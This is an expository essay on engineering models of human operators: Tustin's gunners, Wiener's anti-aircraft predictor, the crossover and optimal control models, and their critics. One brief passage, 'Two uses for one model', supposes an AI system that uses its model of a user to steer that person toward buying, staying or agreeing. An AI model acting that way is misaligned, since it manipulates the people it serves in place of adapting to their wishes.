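# Engineering Models of the Human Operator and What They Imply for AI Systems That Predict and Shape Human Behavior

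## Why engineers treated people as parts of a control system

A human operator model is a mathematical description of how a person controls a machine. It predicts the person's hand movements from what the person sees, such as the gap between a gunsight and its target. Engineers built the first models in the 1940s for gunners, and later built others for pilots and drivers. They described people with the equations they already used for motors and automatic steering gear, because a gun and its gunner move as one system, and nobody can predict how well the two will aim from the gun's properties alone.

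In some tasks the equations predicted people's behavior well. Some AI systems now also learn how people respond and use this to choose what to show or say next. The engineering work is much older, and researchers have spent decades taking measurements and debating what its equations describe.

### Feedback, and how it goes wrong

Control engineers start from the *feedback loop*, in which a system measures the result of its own action and uses the measurement to set its next action. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the example of a household thermostat in *Cybernetics* (1948). The thermostat increases the flow of fuel to the furnace when the house is colder than the set temperature and cuts the flow when the house is warmer. The set temperature is the *reference signal*, the state that the controller is meant to bring about. The difference between the set temperature and the actual temperature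 is the *error*. The furnace and the house together are the *controlled element*, the machine or process under control.

*Gain* is the strength of the correction, here the amount of extra fuel for each degree of error. *Delay* is the time between an action and its effect, say ten minutes for the heat to reach the thermostat. High gain removes an error quickly, but with a delay, the furnace keeps burning hard after enough heat is on its way. The temperature overshoots its target, and the correction in the other direction overshoots too. If each swing is larger than the last, the loop is *unstable*.

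To predict instability before building anything, engineers consider slow and fast swings separately. A system's *frequency response* describes how large the output swing is, and how far it lags behind the input, at each speed of swing. For a linear system, one whose output doubles when its input doubles and whose responses to separate inputs add, a single equation, the *transfer function*, gives the same information. A house follows a slow cycle of heating closely and hardly responds to a fast one. The *crossover frequency* lies somewhere between these. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, define it as the frequency at which the combined gain of controller and controlled element equals one, which means that a swing travels around the loop and comes back the same size.

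A correction that arrives half a cycle late, or 180 degrees, adds to the error instead of reducing it. The *phase margin* is how much more lag the loop can have at the crossover frequency before this happens. If the crossover frequency in an idealized house is one cycle per hour, the ten-minute delay is a sixth of a cycle, or 60 degrees. The house also stores heat, so its temperature trails the furnace by about a quarter of a cycle, or another 90 degrees. The total lag is 150 degrees, which leaves a margin of 30. Raising the gain by half moves the crossover frequency up to one cycle every forty minutes. The ten-minute delay is then a quarter of a cycle, so the total lag reaches 180 degrees and the temperature never settles.

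A person at the controls of a machine fits into the same diagram. In the basic arrangement McRuer and Krendel describe, a display shows the error, the operator moves a stick, the stick moves the machine, and the machine's movement changes the error on the display. Most machines of this kind keep moving after the operator's hand has stopped, so the operator has to keep acting. The operator also has a gain and a delay. Whether an aircraft holds its course or swings about it therefore depends on the pilot as much as on the wings, and an engineer needs numbers for both to calculate which will happen.

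### Why the calculation looked hopeless

Aircraft designers knew early on that the pilot was part of the design problem. In 1901, two years before his first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told a meeting of engineers that people already knew how to build adequate wings and engines, but that balancing and steering were still unsolved. For decades afterwards, designers matched aircraft to pilots largely by trial and error.

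In 1930 W. L. Crowley and Sylvia Skan explained, in a report for the Aeronautical Research Committee in Britain, why it was hard to calculate how an aircraft moves with a pilot aboard. The calculation needs a law that connects what the pilot perceives with what the pilot does. An engineer might measure the law that gives the best performance in one aircraft, but the measurement would not apply to another, because the same pilot would change methods to suit the new aircraft, perhaps without noticing. Engineers could not prepare for every case in advance either. Crowley and Skan judged the mathematics almost impossible and wrote that the laws open to a pilot were "too numerous for a general analysis."

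McRuer and Krendel, who quote this passage, thought the problem was even worse, because the pilot's response changes with the surroundings, the procedure and the pilot's own condition, such as fatigue or motivation, as well as with the aircraft. Experimental psychologists of the period also regarded variability as the defining feature of human behavior.

The objection is strong against anyone who hopes to measure "the pilot" once and reuse the result, but it does not show that pilots are unpredictable. Crowley and Skan's pilot changes methods in order to perform well in the new aircraft. If the change depends on the aircraft in some regular way, an engineer who knows the aircraft can work out the change, and a law of pilot behavior can include it. Engineers eventually found such a regularity, which the crossover model describes, but in 1930 they had no good way to look for one. McRuer and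 Krendel considered the lack of a quantitative theory of feedback the larger obstacle, because without one engineers could not have used even good measurements of pilots.

### Tustin's gunners

That theory matured in the early 1940s, as armies were acquiring complex weapons that worked only with a human operator. One was the power-driven gun. The gunner, or "layer," turned a handle to make a motor swing the gun, and watched how far the aim was from a moving target. Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer in England, set out to measure what the gunner contributed and reported on the work in 1944.

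Tustin hoped to find that the relation between error and hand movement was approximately linear, because the mathematics of *servomechanisms*, devices that use feedback to make their output follow a command, was well developed for linear systems. If a gunner was close enough to linear, an engineer could put the gunner's equation into the loop in place of an automatic device's and calculate how the whole system would behave. Tustin needed the linear law to hold only "within the range of practical requirements," so engineers could use it to design guns without assuming that people are linear by nature.

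He recorded the movement of the handle and the error of aim while gunners followed a simulated target. The response was not linear. Even so, a "nearest linear law" approximated it to a useful extent, and in symbols it has this form:

handle speed at time *t* ≈ *a* · *e*(*t* − *τ*) + *b* · *e*′(*t* − *τ*)

Here *e* is the error, *e*′ is the rate at which the error is changing, *τ* is a delay, and *a* and *b* are constants. The first term makes the handle turn faster when the error is larger. The second makes it turn faster when the error is growing and slower when the error is shrinking, which partly makes up for the delay. The delay matched the known time for nerve transmission.

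This law predicts smooth movements, but the actual movements were jerky and varied in a way that looked haphazard. Tustin therefore described them with an equation, called the describing function, and a remnant, the part of the movement that the equation did not explain. McRuer and Krendel credit him with introducing both concepts.

The delay also limited accuracy. When a target changes course, the gunner's hand keeps responding to the old error until *τ* has passed, however skilled the gunner is. Tustin calculated the best accuracy that an otherwise ideal operator could reach with each of several types of controller, so that designers could compare them. Treating the gunner as a component was useful because engineers could change the machinery but not the gunner's nerves, and a good description of the gunner showed them what to change in the gun.

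In the United States, A. Sobczyk and R. S. Phillips at the MIT Radiation Laboratory and H. K. Weiss at Aberdeen Proving Ground independently made the same near-linear assumption as Tustin in studies of gun tracking.

### Wiener's enemy pilot

The target aircraft also had a person at the controls. In September 1940 Norbert Wiener, then at MIT, offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. He was soon working with Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Aircraft had become so fast relative to shells that a gunner who aimed at an aircraft's current position was certain to miss. *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison, gives the flight time of a shell as up to 20 seconds (Najafi and Galison, 2003).

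Pilots cannot dodge as freely as a good poker player bluffs. Wiener conceded that one who could would be very hard to hit. Too sharp a turn at high speed makes the pilot faint and may break up the plane. Moving the controls directly changes only the plane's acceleration, which takes time to change its velocity and more time to change its position. A pilot under fire is also likely to fall back on a trained pattern. These limits are mostly physical, and only the reliance on training is a fact about the pilot's mind, so a successful forecast would not have shown that anybody had understood the pilot.

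The predictor was to treat the aircraft's path as a series of measurements and forecast the next position as a weighted sum of earlier ones:

forecast = *w*₀ · (position now) + *w*₁ · (position one step ago) + *w*₂ · (position two steps ago) + …

The best weights minimize the average squared error of the forecast. Wiener's theory also gives the error that remains with these weights. This error comes from influences on the path that have not yet occurred and have left no trace in the record, and it grows as the forecast reaches further ahead.

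The project failed because of that growth. By Galison's account, the machine never predicted well more than a couple of seconds ahead, and a shell took far longer to reach a plane. Within those few seconds, the forecasts were good enough that visiting officials found them uncanny. The machine began each run with no data and learned from one pilot's flying, and data from one pilot did not predict another well. It also did not distinguish the pilot from the plane. If the aircraft rocked from side to side every two seconds, the machine treated the motion the same way whether the cause was a design flaw, a clumsy pilot or a gusty wind.

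Wiener applied the same analysis to his own side. He wrote that engineers had to know the gunner's characteristics to build them mathematically into the machine that the gunner controlled. For Galison, the project's central lesson was that ally and enemy became servomechanisms within a single system. He also argues that people formed this image to deal with an enemy whom nobody could question, and then applied it to themselves.

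This is persuasive as an account of Wiener's own thinking. Andrew Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* likewise describes how an unsuccessful predictor led Wiener to think of purpose in general as negative feedback, a process that shrinks the gap between a present state and an intended one. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published that view in 1943 and applied it to machines, animals and people. They had some medical evidence. Wiener and Bigelow had asked Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot when they reach for an object and then swing back and forth uncontrollably, as a badly adjusted feedback loop would. Rosenblueth immediately recognized the condition as purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum.

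Galison's account fits the history of operator modeling less well. Tustin began with friendly gunners, whom he could observe and question freely, and he too ended with an equation relating input to output. The method needs a record of what a person perceived and did, but not the person's cooperation, so it works on an enemy or anyone else.

The 1943 paper defined purposeful behavior, roughly, as behavior that an observer may interpret as directed toward some final condition. In 1950, the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that this definition would cover a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve. Wiener and a colleague replied that guided missiles and predictors are active in a way that passive objects are not. This distinguishes missiles from clocks, but an observer who can predict where a movement will end still has not shown that anyone wanted it to end there.

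### Two uses for one model

Tustin modeled the gunner to help him, while Wiener modeled the pilot to shoot him down. This difference can't be seen in the form of their equations, because it lies in who has the model and what they want to use it for.

An AI system that learns how its user responds could use what it learns in two ways. It can adapt to the user, as a designer fits a gun's controls to a gunner, for instance by giving shorter answers to someone who never reads the long ones. It can also steer the user toward its objective by picking the message most likely to make that person buy, stay or agree. Wiener's predictor could only forecast what the pilot would do, whereas the AI system also chooses much of what its user sees. A correct prediction could therefore mean that the system is adapting to what the person wants, or that it is getting the person to do what it was built to bring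 about.

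## The crossover model and the optimal control model

Tustin measured gunners on only one kind of gun. Crowley and Skan had argued that a person would follow a different law with a different machine, and testing this meant changing the machine and measuring the person again. After the war the US Navy and Air Force paid for such measurements, and by 1974 McRuer and Krendel could list nineteen sets, beginning with Tustin's. The person's law did change with the machine, but so regularly that the person and machine together behaved in nearly the same way each time.

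### One operator at several machines

McRuer and Krendel introduce this finding with a demonstration. A professional instructor pilot held a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger and used it to control a machine simulated on an analog computer. A cathode-ray tube showed only how far the machine was from a moving target, and the pilot tried to keep this error at zero. Engineers call this task *compensatory tracking*. The target moved seemingly at random, so the pilot could not learn its path and act ahead of it. Because the machine was simulated, the experimenters could change it while keeping the display, the stick and the goal the same.

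In a *rate control*, the stick's position sets the machine's speed. Steering a car at moderate speed is roughly like this, because the heading keeps changing for as long as the driver holds the wheel to one side. With this kind of control, the record of the stick looked like the record of the error, rescaled and shifted 0.14 seconds later, apart from a few small wiggles. The pilot acted as a delayed gain, meaning that twice the error produced twice the stick movement after the delay.

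In a *position control*, the stick sets the machine's position directly. With this control, the record of the stick looked like the error's *integral* (its running total over time) rather than the error itself, delayed by 0.18 seconds, so a small error that persisted made the hand move further and further. This record came from a different person, who was not a pilot and had little training, so its delay is not directly comparable with the others.

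With an *acceleration control*, the stick sets how quickly the speed changes. For example, if a pilot turns a spacecraft without damping by pushing the stick and then centering it, the craft keeps rotating until the pilot pushes the other way. A pilot who responded only to the size of the error would reach the target still moving and overshoot it. The instructor pilot instead moved the stick roughly in proportion to how fast the error was changing, with a delay of 0.43 seconds. This response is called *lead*, because the rate of change indicates where the error is heading.

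Engineers write these operations in terms of frequency. Here *ω* is the frequency of a swing in radians per second (one cycle is 2π radians), and *j* is the square root of −1, which is used to represent timing. Multiplying by *jω* gives the rate of change, and dividing by *jω* integrates. A delay of *τ* seconds appears as the factor exp(−*jωτ*), which makes a swing later without changing its size. The machine's transfer function is *Hc*, with gain *Kc*, and the operator's equation is *Hp*, with gain *Kp*.

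The table gives McRuer and Krendel's results for these three machines and three more: a rate control that responds sluggishly, and two unstable machines, in which any error grows unless the operator acts. The third and fourth columns omit the delay factor to save space, and *K* stands for *Kp* times *Kc*.

| Machine | *Hc* | *Hp* | *Hp* · *Hc* | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position control | *Kc* | *Kp* / *jω* | *K* / *jω* | 0.18 (other subject) |
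| Rate control | *Kc* / *jω* | *Kp* | *K* / *jω* | 0.14 |
| Sluggish rate control | *Kc* / [*jω*(*jω* + 3)] | *Kp*(*jω* + 3) | *K* / *jω* | 0.16 |
| Acceleration control | *Kc* / (*jω*)² | *Kp* · *jω* | *K* / *jω* | 0.43 |
| Unstable | *Kc* / (*jω* − 2) | *Kp* | *K* / (*jω* − 2) | 0.07 |
| Unstable and sluggish | *Kc* / [(*jω* + 3)(*jω* − 1.5)] | *Kp*(*jω* + 3) | *K* / (*jω* − 1.5) | 0.20 |

### Separating the describing function from the remnant

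Each entry for *Hp* is a describing function like the one Tustin fitted to his gunners, and the wiggles it misses are the remnant. In the demonstration, McRuer and Krendel found the delays by sliding one record along the other until the two matched by eye. Researchers needed a more exact method for serious measurement.

A target made up of about ten sine waves with known frequencies works well for measuring *Hp*, because a linear system responds only at the frequencies it receives. At each frequency, the engineer compares the swing of the stick with the swing of the error. The ratio of their sizes and the difference in their timing give *Hp* at that frequency. Stick movement that does not correlate with the target counts as remnant.

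The operator's response is easy to mismeasure because the operator's movements also change the error. If the target hardly moves, most of the error comes from the operator's own stray movements passing through the machine. An engineer who compares the stick with the error will then get −1/*Hc*, the negative inverse of the machine's equation, which contains nothing about the person. McRuer and Krendel think this may be the most common pitfall in the field. Comparing both the stick and the error with the target avoids it, because nothing in the loop affects the target.

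The measured remnant is smooth, without the sharp peaks at particular frequencies that would appear if the operator sampled the error at fixed intervals. It also grows with the error. This suggests that most of it arises while the operator processes what the display shows, since a steady hand tremor would not depend on the error. McRuer and Krendel's best guess is that the operator's delay or gain varies randomly from moment to moment. They favor the delay but admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

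### What stays the same

In the first four rows of the table, the product of *Hp* and *Hc* is identical. In the last two it differs at low frequencies, but for swings well above 1.5 or 2 radians per second the extra number hardly matters and the product again approaches *K*/*jω*. With the delay written back in, this is the crossover model:

*Hp*(*jω*) · *Hc*(*jω*) ≈ (*ωc* / *jω*) · exp(−*jωτe*)

The left side is the response of the person and the machine in sequence, from the error on the display to the machine's movement. The crossover frequency, *ωc*, equals *K* here. The effective delay, *τe*, combines the time the operator takes to see, decide and move with any short lags in the machine. Dividing by *jω* makes the loop an integrator, so a persistent error produces a growing correction. The heated house has the same form, with stored heat providing the integration and the furnace the delay.

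An engineer who knows the machine's dynamics, *Hc*, can therefore work out the person's, *Hp*, by dividing the right side of the equation by *Hc*. If the machine integrates once, the person has to supply only a gain. If it integrates twice, the person has to supply lead to undo one integration, and if it does not integrate at all, the person has to integrate. The rule holds only near the crossover frequency, and only for practiced operators who give the task their full attention. It also partly reflects the task, since any controller that keeps the error small without going unstable needs a loop of roughly this shape.

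### How much delay the loop can stand

The crossover model makes it easy to calculate stability. At the crossover frequency, the integration makes a swing a quarter of a cycle late, which is π/2 radians, and the delay adds *ωc* · *τe* radians. The loop is on the edge of instability when the total lag reaches half a cycle, or π radians:

π/2 + *ωc* · *τe* = π, so the limit is *ωc* · *τe* = π/2

The phase margin is therefore π/2 − *ωc* · *τe*.

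Suppose the crossover frequency is 4 radians per second, a little over half a cycle per second, and the effective delay is 0.2 seconds. The delay adds 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 radians of phase lag, or 46 degrees, which leaves a comfortable phase margin of 90 − 46 = 44 degrees. If a slow flight computer adds another 0.15 seconds of delay, the lag grows to 4 × 0.35 = 1.4 radians, or 80 degrees, and the margin falls to 10 degrees. The loop is still stable, but every disturbance sets off swings that die away slowly. If the operator responded to errors just over 12 percent more strongly, the swings would grow, as in pilot-induced oscillation.

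The operator can recover the original margin by responding more gently, until the crossover frequency is about 2.3 radians per second. This has a price, which McRuer and Krendel estimate with a formula they call the one-third law:

(mean squared error) / (mean squared target movement) ≈ ⅓ · (*ωi* / *ωc*)²

Here *ωi* is the highest frequency in the target's movement. For a slow target with *ωi* of 1 radian per second, the typical error rises from about 14 percent to about 25 percent of the target's typical movement, not counting the remnant. The extra 0.15 seconds therefore reduces either the operator's stability or accuracy.

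In one set of experiments, typical values for a rate control were a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second and a delay of 0.18 seconds, which leave a phase margin of about 41 degrees. For an acceleration control, the values were 3.25 radians per second and 0.33 seconds, which leave about 29 degrees. The loop has the same form in both cases, but with the acceleration control it responds more slowly and is closer to instability.

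### Predicting an operator nobody has measured

McRuer and Krendel give adjustment rules for finding *ωc* and *τe* for a new machine, since the equation alone does not give them. The rules summarize many experiments.

The engineer first chooses the operator's response (a gain, an integration or a lead) that makes the product fall in inverse proportion to frequency near crossover. If the machine is sluggish in that range, the operator supplies a lead to cancel the sluggishness, as the instructor pilot did.

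That choice determines a base delay. McRuer and Krendel report that the average across experiments ranges from about 0.3 seconds when the operator integrates to about 0.8 seconds when the operator has to respond to the acceleration of the error. These figures apply to a nearly still target. The engineer subtracts 0.08 seconds for each radian per second of target bandwidth, because operators tense their muscles when a target moves quickly, and tense muscles respond sooner.

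The engineer can then use the stability limit to predict the crossover frequency and phase margin without testing an operator. Operators behave as if they raised their gain until the loop would be on the edge of instability with the base delay. They react faster to a moving target, and the shorter delay provides the stability margin. If the base delay is 0.35 seconds, the crossover frequency is π/2 divided by 0.35, or about 4.5 radians per second. With a target bandwidth of 2.5 radians per second, the delay falls to 0.15 seconds and the phase margin is about 51 degrees.

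Changing the machine's gain doesn't change the crossover frequency. If a designer makes the machine twice as responsive, the operator learns to move the stick half as far. But once the target's bandwidth passes about 80 percent of the crossover frequency, the operator's gain drops sharply. In this range, responding harder increases the error, because the target has already moved elsewhere by the time each correction arrives.

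For tracking tasks of this kind, the rules supply the calculation that Crowley and Skan had judged almost impossible.

### What the adaptation costs the operator

The delays in the table are longest where the operator supplies the most lead. Lead also increases the remnant, and with an acceleration control the operator's hand tends to move in separate pulses rather than smoothly. Pilots also give an aircraft worse scores on the standard handling scale as the lead they must supply increases.

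McRuer and Krendel describe an experiment that measured the effort more directly. Pilots worked on a main tracking task while also controlling a second, unstable machine. The equipment made the second machine steadily more unstable while the pilot kept the main error below a set limit, and less unstable when the error grew too large. The level at which the instability settled showed how much capacity the main task left over. These scores agreed closely with the pilots' own ratings, so how hard a person is working can differ greatly even when the tracking record is good.

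Researchers also used the stability limit to measure an operator's delay. In the "critical task," an operator tries to keep an unstable machine under control while the experimenter gradually makes its error grow faster, until the operator loses control. The growth rate at that point depends almost entirely on this delay. Several laboratories used the task to study the effects of alcohol, other drugs, heat, noise and fatigue.

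### The precision model

The crossover model lumps everything about the operator's body into one delay. To describe a wider range of frequencies, researchers use the *precision model*, which gives *Hp* as a product of separate parts. In the notation of Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017), in *Manual Control Cybernetics*, it is:

*Hp*(*jω*) = *Kp* · [(*TL* · *jω* + 1) / (*TI* · *jω* + 1)] · [(*TK* · *jω* + 1) / (*T′K* · *jω* + 1)] · exp(−*jωτ*) · *Hnm*(*jω*)

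The first bracket is the *equalization*, which represents most of the operator's adaptation to the controlled system. For an acceleration control, a large *TL* gives lead. For a position control, a large *TI* gives something close to integration. For a rate control, both can be near zero, which leaves only the gain.

The second bracket adds some lag to very slow corrections. McRuer and Krendel suspected that this lag came from the muscles, but nobody had found the physiological connection. Tustin's law for his gunners already had something like it. In his law, handle speed depends on the error and its rate of change, which is the same as handle position depending on the error's integral and the error itself. For a rate control like his gun, the dependence on the error itself is the gain that the crossover model predicts. The integral adds lag at low frequencies.

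The factor exp(−*jωτ*) now covers only pure delay, because *Hnm* describes the muscles and limb separately:

*Hnm*(*jω*) = 1 / {(*TN* · *jω* + 1) · [(*jω* / *ωnm*)² + 2*ζnm* · *jω* / *ωnm* + 1]}

The first factor is a simple lag with time constant *TN*. The second describes a limb that behaves like a weight on a spring, with natural frequency *ωnm* and damping *ζnm*, which determines how quickly its vibrations die out. For feet on stiff rudder pedals, McRuer and Krendel give a natural frequency of 19 radians per second, or about three cycles per second. This is far above the crossover frequency, so the simpler model can treat the muscles as a small additional delay. A stick that moves freely adds about 0.1 seconds of delay compared with one on a stiff spring.

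Adding terms lets the model fit more of the data, but each term adds another number to measure. According to Mulder and colleagues, researchers now often leave out the low-frequency bracket and keep only the spring-like part of *Hnm*.

### The optimal control model

The adjustment rules are simple to apply with one display and one stick. But a pilot hovering an aircraft watches several quantities and controls motions that affect one another, so it is not obvious which signal drives which movement. Kleinman and Baron (1971), in *Manned Vehicle Systems Analysis by Means of Modern Control Theory*, thought that extending the older methods to such tasks took too much intuition and "artistry." In 1970, they and Levison, their colleague at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, had published an alternative called the *optimal control model*. It assumes that a well-trained and well-motivated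 operator does as well as the limits of human perception and movement allow.

The diagram in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Manual Control II* divides the operator into a series of steps, starting with perception. The operator sees the error and how fast it is changing, but late and imperfectly, so the model delays each signal and adds random "observation noise." This noise is the model's explanation of the remnant. An earlier model by Elkind and colleagues left out the remnant. It predicted pilots' gains to within a factor of two, but Kleinman and Baron report that it predicted the pilots' performance poorly.

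The next step is estimation, for which the model gives the operator an *internal model* (a working knowledge of how the machine moves) and a *Kalman filter* (a standard procedure for combining a prediction with a noisy observation). Suppose the internal model predicts an error of 10 millimeters and the display appears to show 14. The best estimate is 12 if the two are equally reliable, and 11 if the observation has three times the variance of the prediction.

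That estimate is already out of date because of the delay, so the prediction step uses the internal model to bring it up to the present. If the error was 11 millimeters and shrinking at 20 millimeters per second, and the delay is 0.2 seconds, the error is now about 7 millimeters.

The last decision is how far to move the stick. The model multiplies each estimated quantity by a gain and adds the results. It chooses the gains that minimize a total cost, which MIT OpenCourseWare writes as

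*J* = ∫ (*A* · *u*² + *B* · *e*²) d*t*

Here *u* is the control movement, *e* is the error, and the weights *A* and *B* express how much the operator minds effort and error. Finally, the model adds "motor noise" to the command, since hands do not do exactly what people intend, and includes the muscles' lag in carrying out the command.

A stripped-down case shows how this cost leads to the behavior in the table. Leave out the noise, the delay and the target's motion, and take a rate control, so that the error changes at the rate *e*′ = −*K* · *u*, where *K* is now the machine's gain. The quantity inside the integral can be rewritten:

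*A* · *u*² + *B* · *e*² = (√*A* · *u* − √*B* · *e*)² + 2√(*AB*) · *u* · *e*

Because *u* equals −*e*′/*K*, the last term adds up over time to √(*AB*) · *e*₀²/*K*, where *e*₀ is the starting error. That total is the same for every way of moving the stick that ends with no error. The operator can reduce only the squared bracket, and makes it zero by choosing

*u* = √(*B*/*A*) · *e*

This is a pure gain, which is what the instructor pilot supplied. For an acceleration control, the same kind of calculation gives a stick movement that depends on both *e* and *e*′, so the lead appears without a separate rule. For a position control, it gives an integrator if the effort is in moving the hand quickly rather than in holding it away from the center.

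### A rule and an assumption

The two models often give similar curves for *Hp*, but they are justified differently. The crossover model describes a regularity that researchers found in data. It does not explain why people behave that way, and it fails for any new machine that people control differently. The optimal control model offers an explanation, that the person is minimizing a cost, and it can be applied to tasks for which nobody has yet worked out adjustment rules. But the model requires someone to specify that cost, which nobody can observe.

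Wierenga (1968) built an early model of the same type in *The Human Operator as an Optimal Filter and Optimal Controller* and acknowledged that the operator's cost function is unknown. In the stripped-down case with fixed weights, doubling the machine's gain doubles the crossover frequency, whereas real operators halve their own gain and keep the crossover frequency constant. An engineer can reproduce the real behavior by quadrupling *A*, or by assuming that the operator tries to limit how fast the machine moves rather than how far the hand moves. Either change makes the model fit, so the tracking record alone cannot show which cost function is right.

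This freedom can protect the assumption from contrary evidence. Kleinman and Baron describe a study by Burchfiel, Elkind and Miller that compared people with an optimal controller on a simple task. The agreement was good, and the experimenters explained the remaining differences by assuming that the people were minimizing a slightly different cost function. That may well be true, but the same explanation would fit almost any steady pattern of control.

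The best answer is to fix the parameter values in advance. Baron reports in *A Brief Overview of the Theory and Application of the Optimal Control* that the 1970 model matched describing functions, remnants and tracking errors in three different tasks with nearly the same values for the human limits. That is much stronger evidence than a separate fit to each task. Mulder and colleagues find models of this type intellectually appealing but still object that they have too many parameters for experiments to validate. Their objection is strongest when researchers want to learn from a tracking record how much noisy perception, the internal model and the cost function each contribute to the behavior, because different combinations can produce the same movements. An engineer who only wants to predict the size of the error doesn't need that breakdown.

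Baron calls the model normative because it computes what a person with certain limits should do. It predicts what people do only when training and motivation have brought them close to that standard and the engineer has correctly identified their goals.

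## How well the models held up

The crossover model also depends on conditions. At the end of their 1974 review, McRuer and Krendel list five assumptions behind any description made up of a describing function and a remnant:

- The target's movement looks random, and its statistical properties stay the same over time.
- The operator's behavior is stable when averaged over time.
- The machine's dynamics do not change.
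- The linear equation covers a usefully large part of what the operator does.
- Treating the remnant as noise does not hide anything more important.

The first two assumptions rely on averages, so they make sense only for recordings of at least 5 to 10 seconds. McRuer and Krendel admit that no equation with constant coefficients adequately describes a pilot over shorter spans. They limit their claim that the machine's dynamics stay constant to the overwhelming majority of non-emergency conditions.

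Critics had attacked the last two assumptions from the beginning. Some felt that a linear equation left out whatever was distinctively human. Others expected a better nonlinear model to explain much of the remnant. McRuer and Krendel replied that no better equation could remove the random variation in the operator's gain and delay, which they thought caused most of the remnant in single-display tasks. They therefore found the model's long success unsurprising: "it should work and it does." They thought no critical research questions remained for most practical purposes.

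McRuer and Krendel describe the results behind this confidence as the best one can expect of a pilot. Even these pilots behaved alike only where the task left them little choice. Near the crossover frequency, a pilot's response hardly varied from run to run. The response varied widely at low frequencies, where changing it barely affects performance, and individual pilots departed from the model in consistent ways that McRuer and Krendel call personal "style." The variation almost disappeared when pilots controlled an unstable machine, which leaves little room for error.

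### Pilots are most linear in good aircraft

In 1963, I. A. M. Hall tested how much of a pilot's behavior a linear equation can describe. The engineer Brian Gaines summarizes the work in his review *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller* (1969). Hall had highly skilled pilots do compensatory tracking with a simulated aircraft, and varied how quickly the aircraft's nose responded (its natural frequency, up to 7 radians per second) and how quickly its swings died out (its damping).

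Hall counted a pilot as linear if the typical size of the remnant was below 5 percent of the typical size of the stick movement. This standard is strict because power is proportional to the square of size, so the remnant had to hold less than a quarter of one percent of the power in the stick movement. Pilots met the standard in aircraft with higher natural frequency and damping, which respond quickly and then settle, but not in slow, weakly damped aircraft.

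The fitted equation also changed with the aircraft, although the delay was always 0.2 seconds. Pilots supplied lead when the aircraft was well damped and fairly quick, and smoothed out the error when the aircraft was fast but poorly damped. Between these conditions, they simply responded in proportion to the error. When the aircraft was both slow and poorly damped, they responded to the acceleration of the error, which is the hardest form of lead to supply.

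In these slow aircraft the pilots also switched the stick between its two extreme positions, which no linear equation predicts. They did this at irregular moments unrelated to when the error passed through zero. Diamantides had seen the same behavior in 1958 and thought that pilots were testing how the aircraft would respond. The switching was stronger in less skilled pilots, and in at least one operator it faded with practice. If Diamantides was right, part of the remnant was deliberate exploration rather than noise.

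Hall then asked the pilots to rate each configuration as if it were a real aircraft, and they gave good ratings to the ones in which they behaved linearly. Hall concluded that linear analysis becomes more accurate as an aircraft's handling improves. Gaines calls this a fair and virtually complete assessment of what linear models are good for. Linear models suit a designer, whose calculations become more reliable as the design approaches its goal, but they are less useful for predicting how a bad aircraft will fail.

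### Adaptation that the fitting creates

Gaines also questioned the field's central finding, that operators adapt to their machines. A controller that always pushes the stick fully left or fully right, whichever reduces the error, can appear to adapt while following a fixed rule. Its output is the same size whatever the error. An engineer who fits a linear equation to it will find a gain roughly equal to the size of the output divided by the size of the error, so if the errors double, the fitted gain halves.

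One regularity behind the crossover model is that operators halve their gain when a machine becomes twice as responsive. A two-position controller can produce the same result without skill. If such a controller keeps a loop swinging by itself, doubling the machine's responsiveness doubles the size of the swings, and the fitted gain halves.

The change in the form of the operator's response is harder to explain away. People supply lead or integration depending on the machine, while a controller that reacts only to the direction of the error never supplies either. People must therefore be adjusting to the machine, even if the adjustment is smaller than the fitted numbers imply.

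Gaines thought the artifact affected real data too. In one recording, an operator tracked a slow sine wave, one cycle every 10 seconds, while the machine's sluggishness varied. With a short lag, the hand traced roughly a sine wave, though in a series of separate movements. With a lag almost three times as long, the hand made large, rapid movements that looked more like a train of pulses. Linear fits to the two stretches would differ greatly, yet Gaines found it plausible that the operator's strategy had not changed, partly because the stretches were only seconds apart. The short gap is weak evidence, because operators can adapt within seconds. In a 1964 experiment cited in Gaines's own review, they began to adapt within half a second of a change in the machine's gain or direction, and had usually brought the error back to its normal level in one to three seconds.

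Other researchers built models around the separate movements. In Lange's 1965 model, the operator looks at the error about every 150 milliseconds and moves the hand with bursts of full force. With a simple position control, the model's output correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with that of trained people. Its errors correlated with theirs at 0.8 to 0.9, which is more informative because everyone who follows a target well produces nearly the same output. The smooth remnant that McRuer and Krendel reported is evidence against sampling at fixed intervals, but not against sampling at random intervals, which Lange suggested as an improvement.

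Very different models of how an operator turns what they see into hand movements can fit tracking data well. The models are even harder to tell apart when the machine responds slowly, because it filters out the quick movements where their predictions differ. For the same reason, an engineer who only needs to know whether the control loop is stable can ignore those movements.

### What practice changes

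In most skilled work, unlike in compensatory tracking, people can learn what comes next, and this changes how they control the machine. In 1960 Ezra Krendel and Duane McRuer, who developed the crossover model, proposed that this change happens in three stages.

In *compensatory* control, a person reacts only to the current error. McRuer and Krendel compare this to a motorist in dense fog who follows the line at the edge of the road.

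In *pursuit* control, the person also responds directly to the target. The ideal response to the target is 1/*Hc*, the inverse of the machine's transfer function, because the machine then turns the hand movement back into the target's own path:

(1/*Hc*) · *Hc* = 1

For a rate control, this means setting the stick according to the target's speed. A person who does this perfectly does not have to wait for an error to appear, and needs to correct only for gusts and slips.

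In *precognitive* control, the person knows the maneuver well enough to perform it as a single practiced movement, as an experienced driver does when overtaking. In one demonstration, a person tracked a regular wave and kept producing a very similar one after the display stopped showing the target or the error. Precognitive control works only while everything else behaves as expected. Even a skilled driver keeps checking, because if the other car speeds up halfway through, the driver has to notice and go back to correcting errors.

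Even after practice, people can return to an earlier stage. Mulder and colleagues note that people fall back on compensatory control under stress, and keep to it when anticipation would not help them. Their control also depends on how fast the pattern repeats. People pick up a rhythm of about 0.5 to 1 cycle per second fairly easily. Below 0.1 cycles per second they only correct errors, and above 2 cycles per second they reproduce the movement only roughly.

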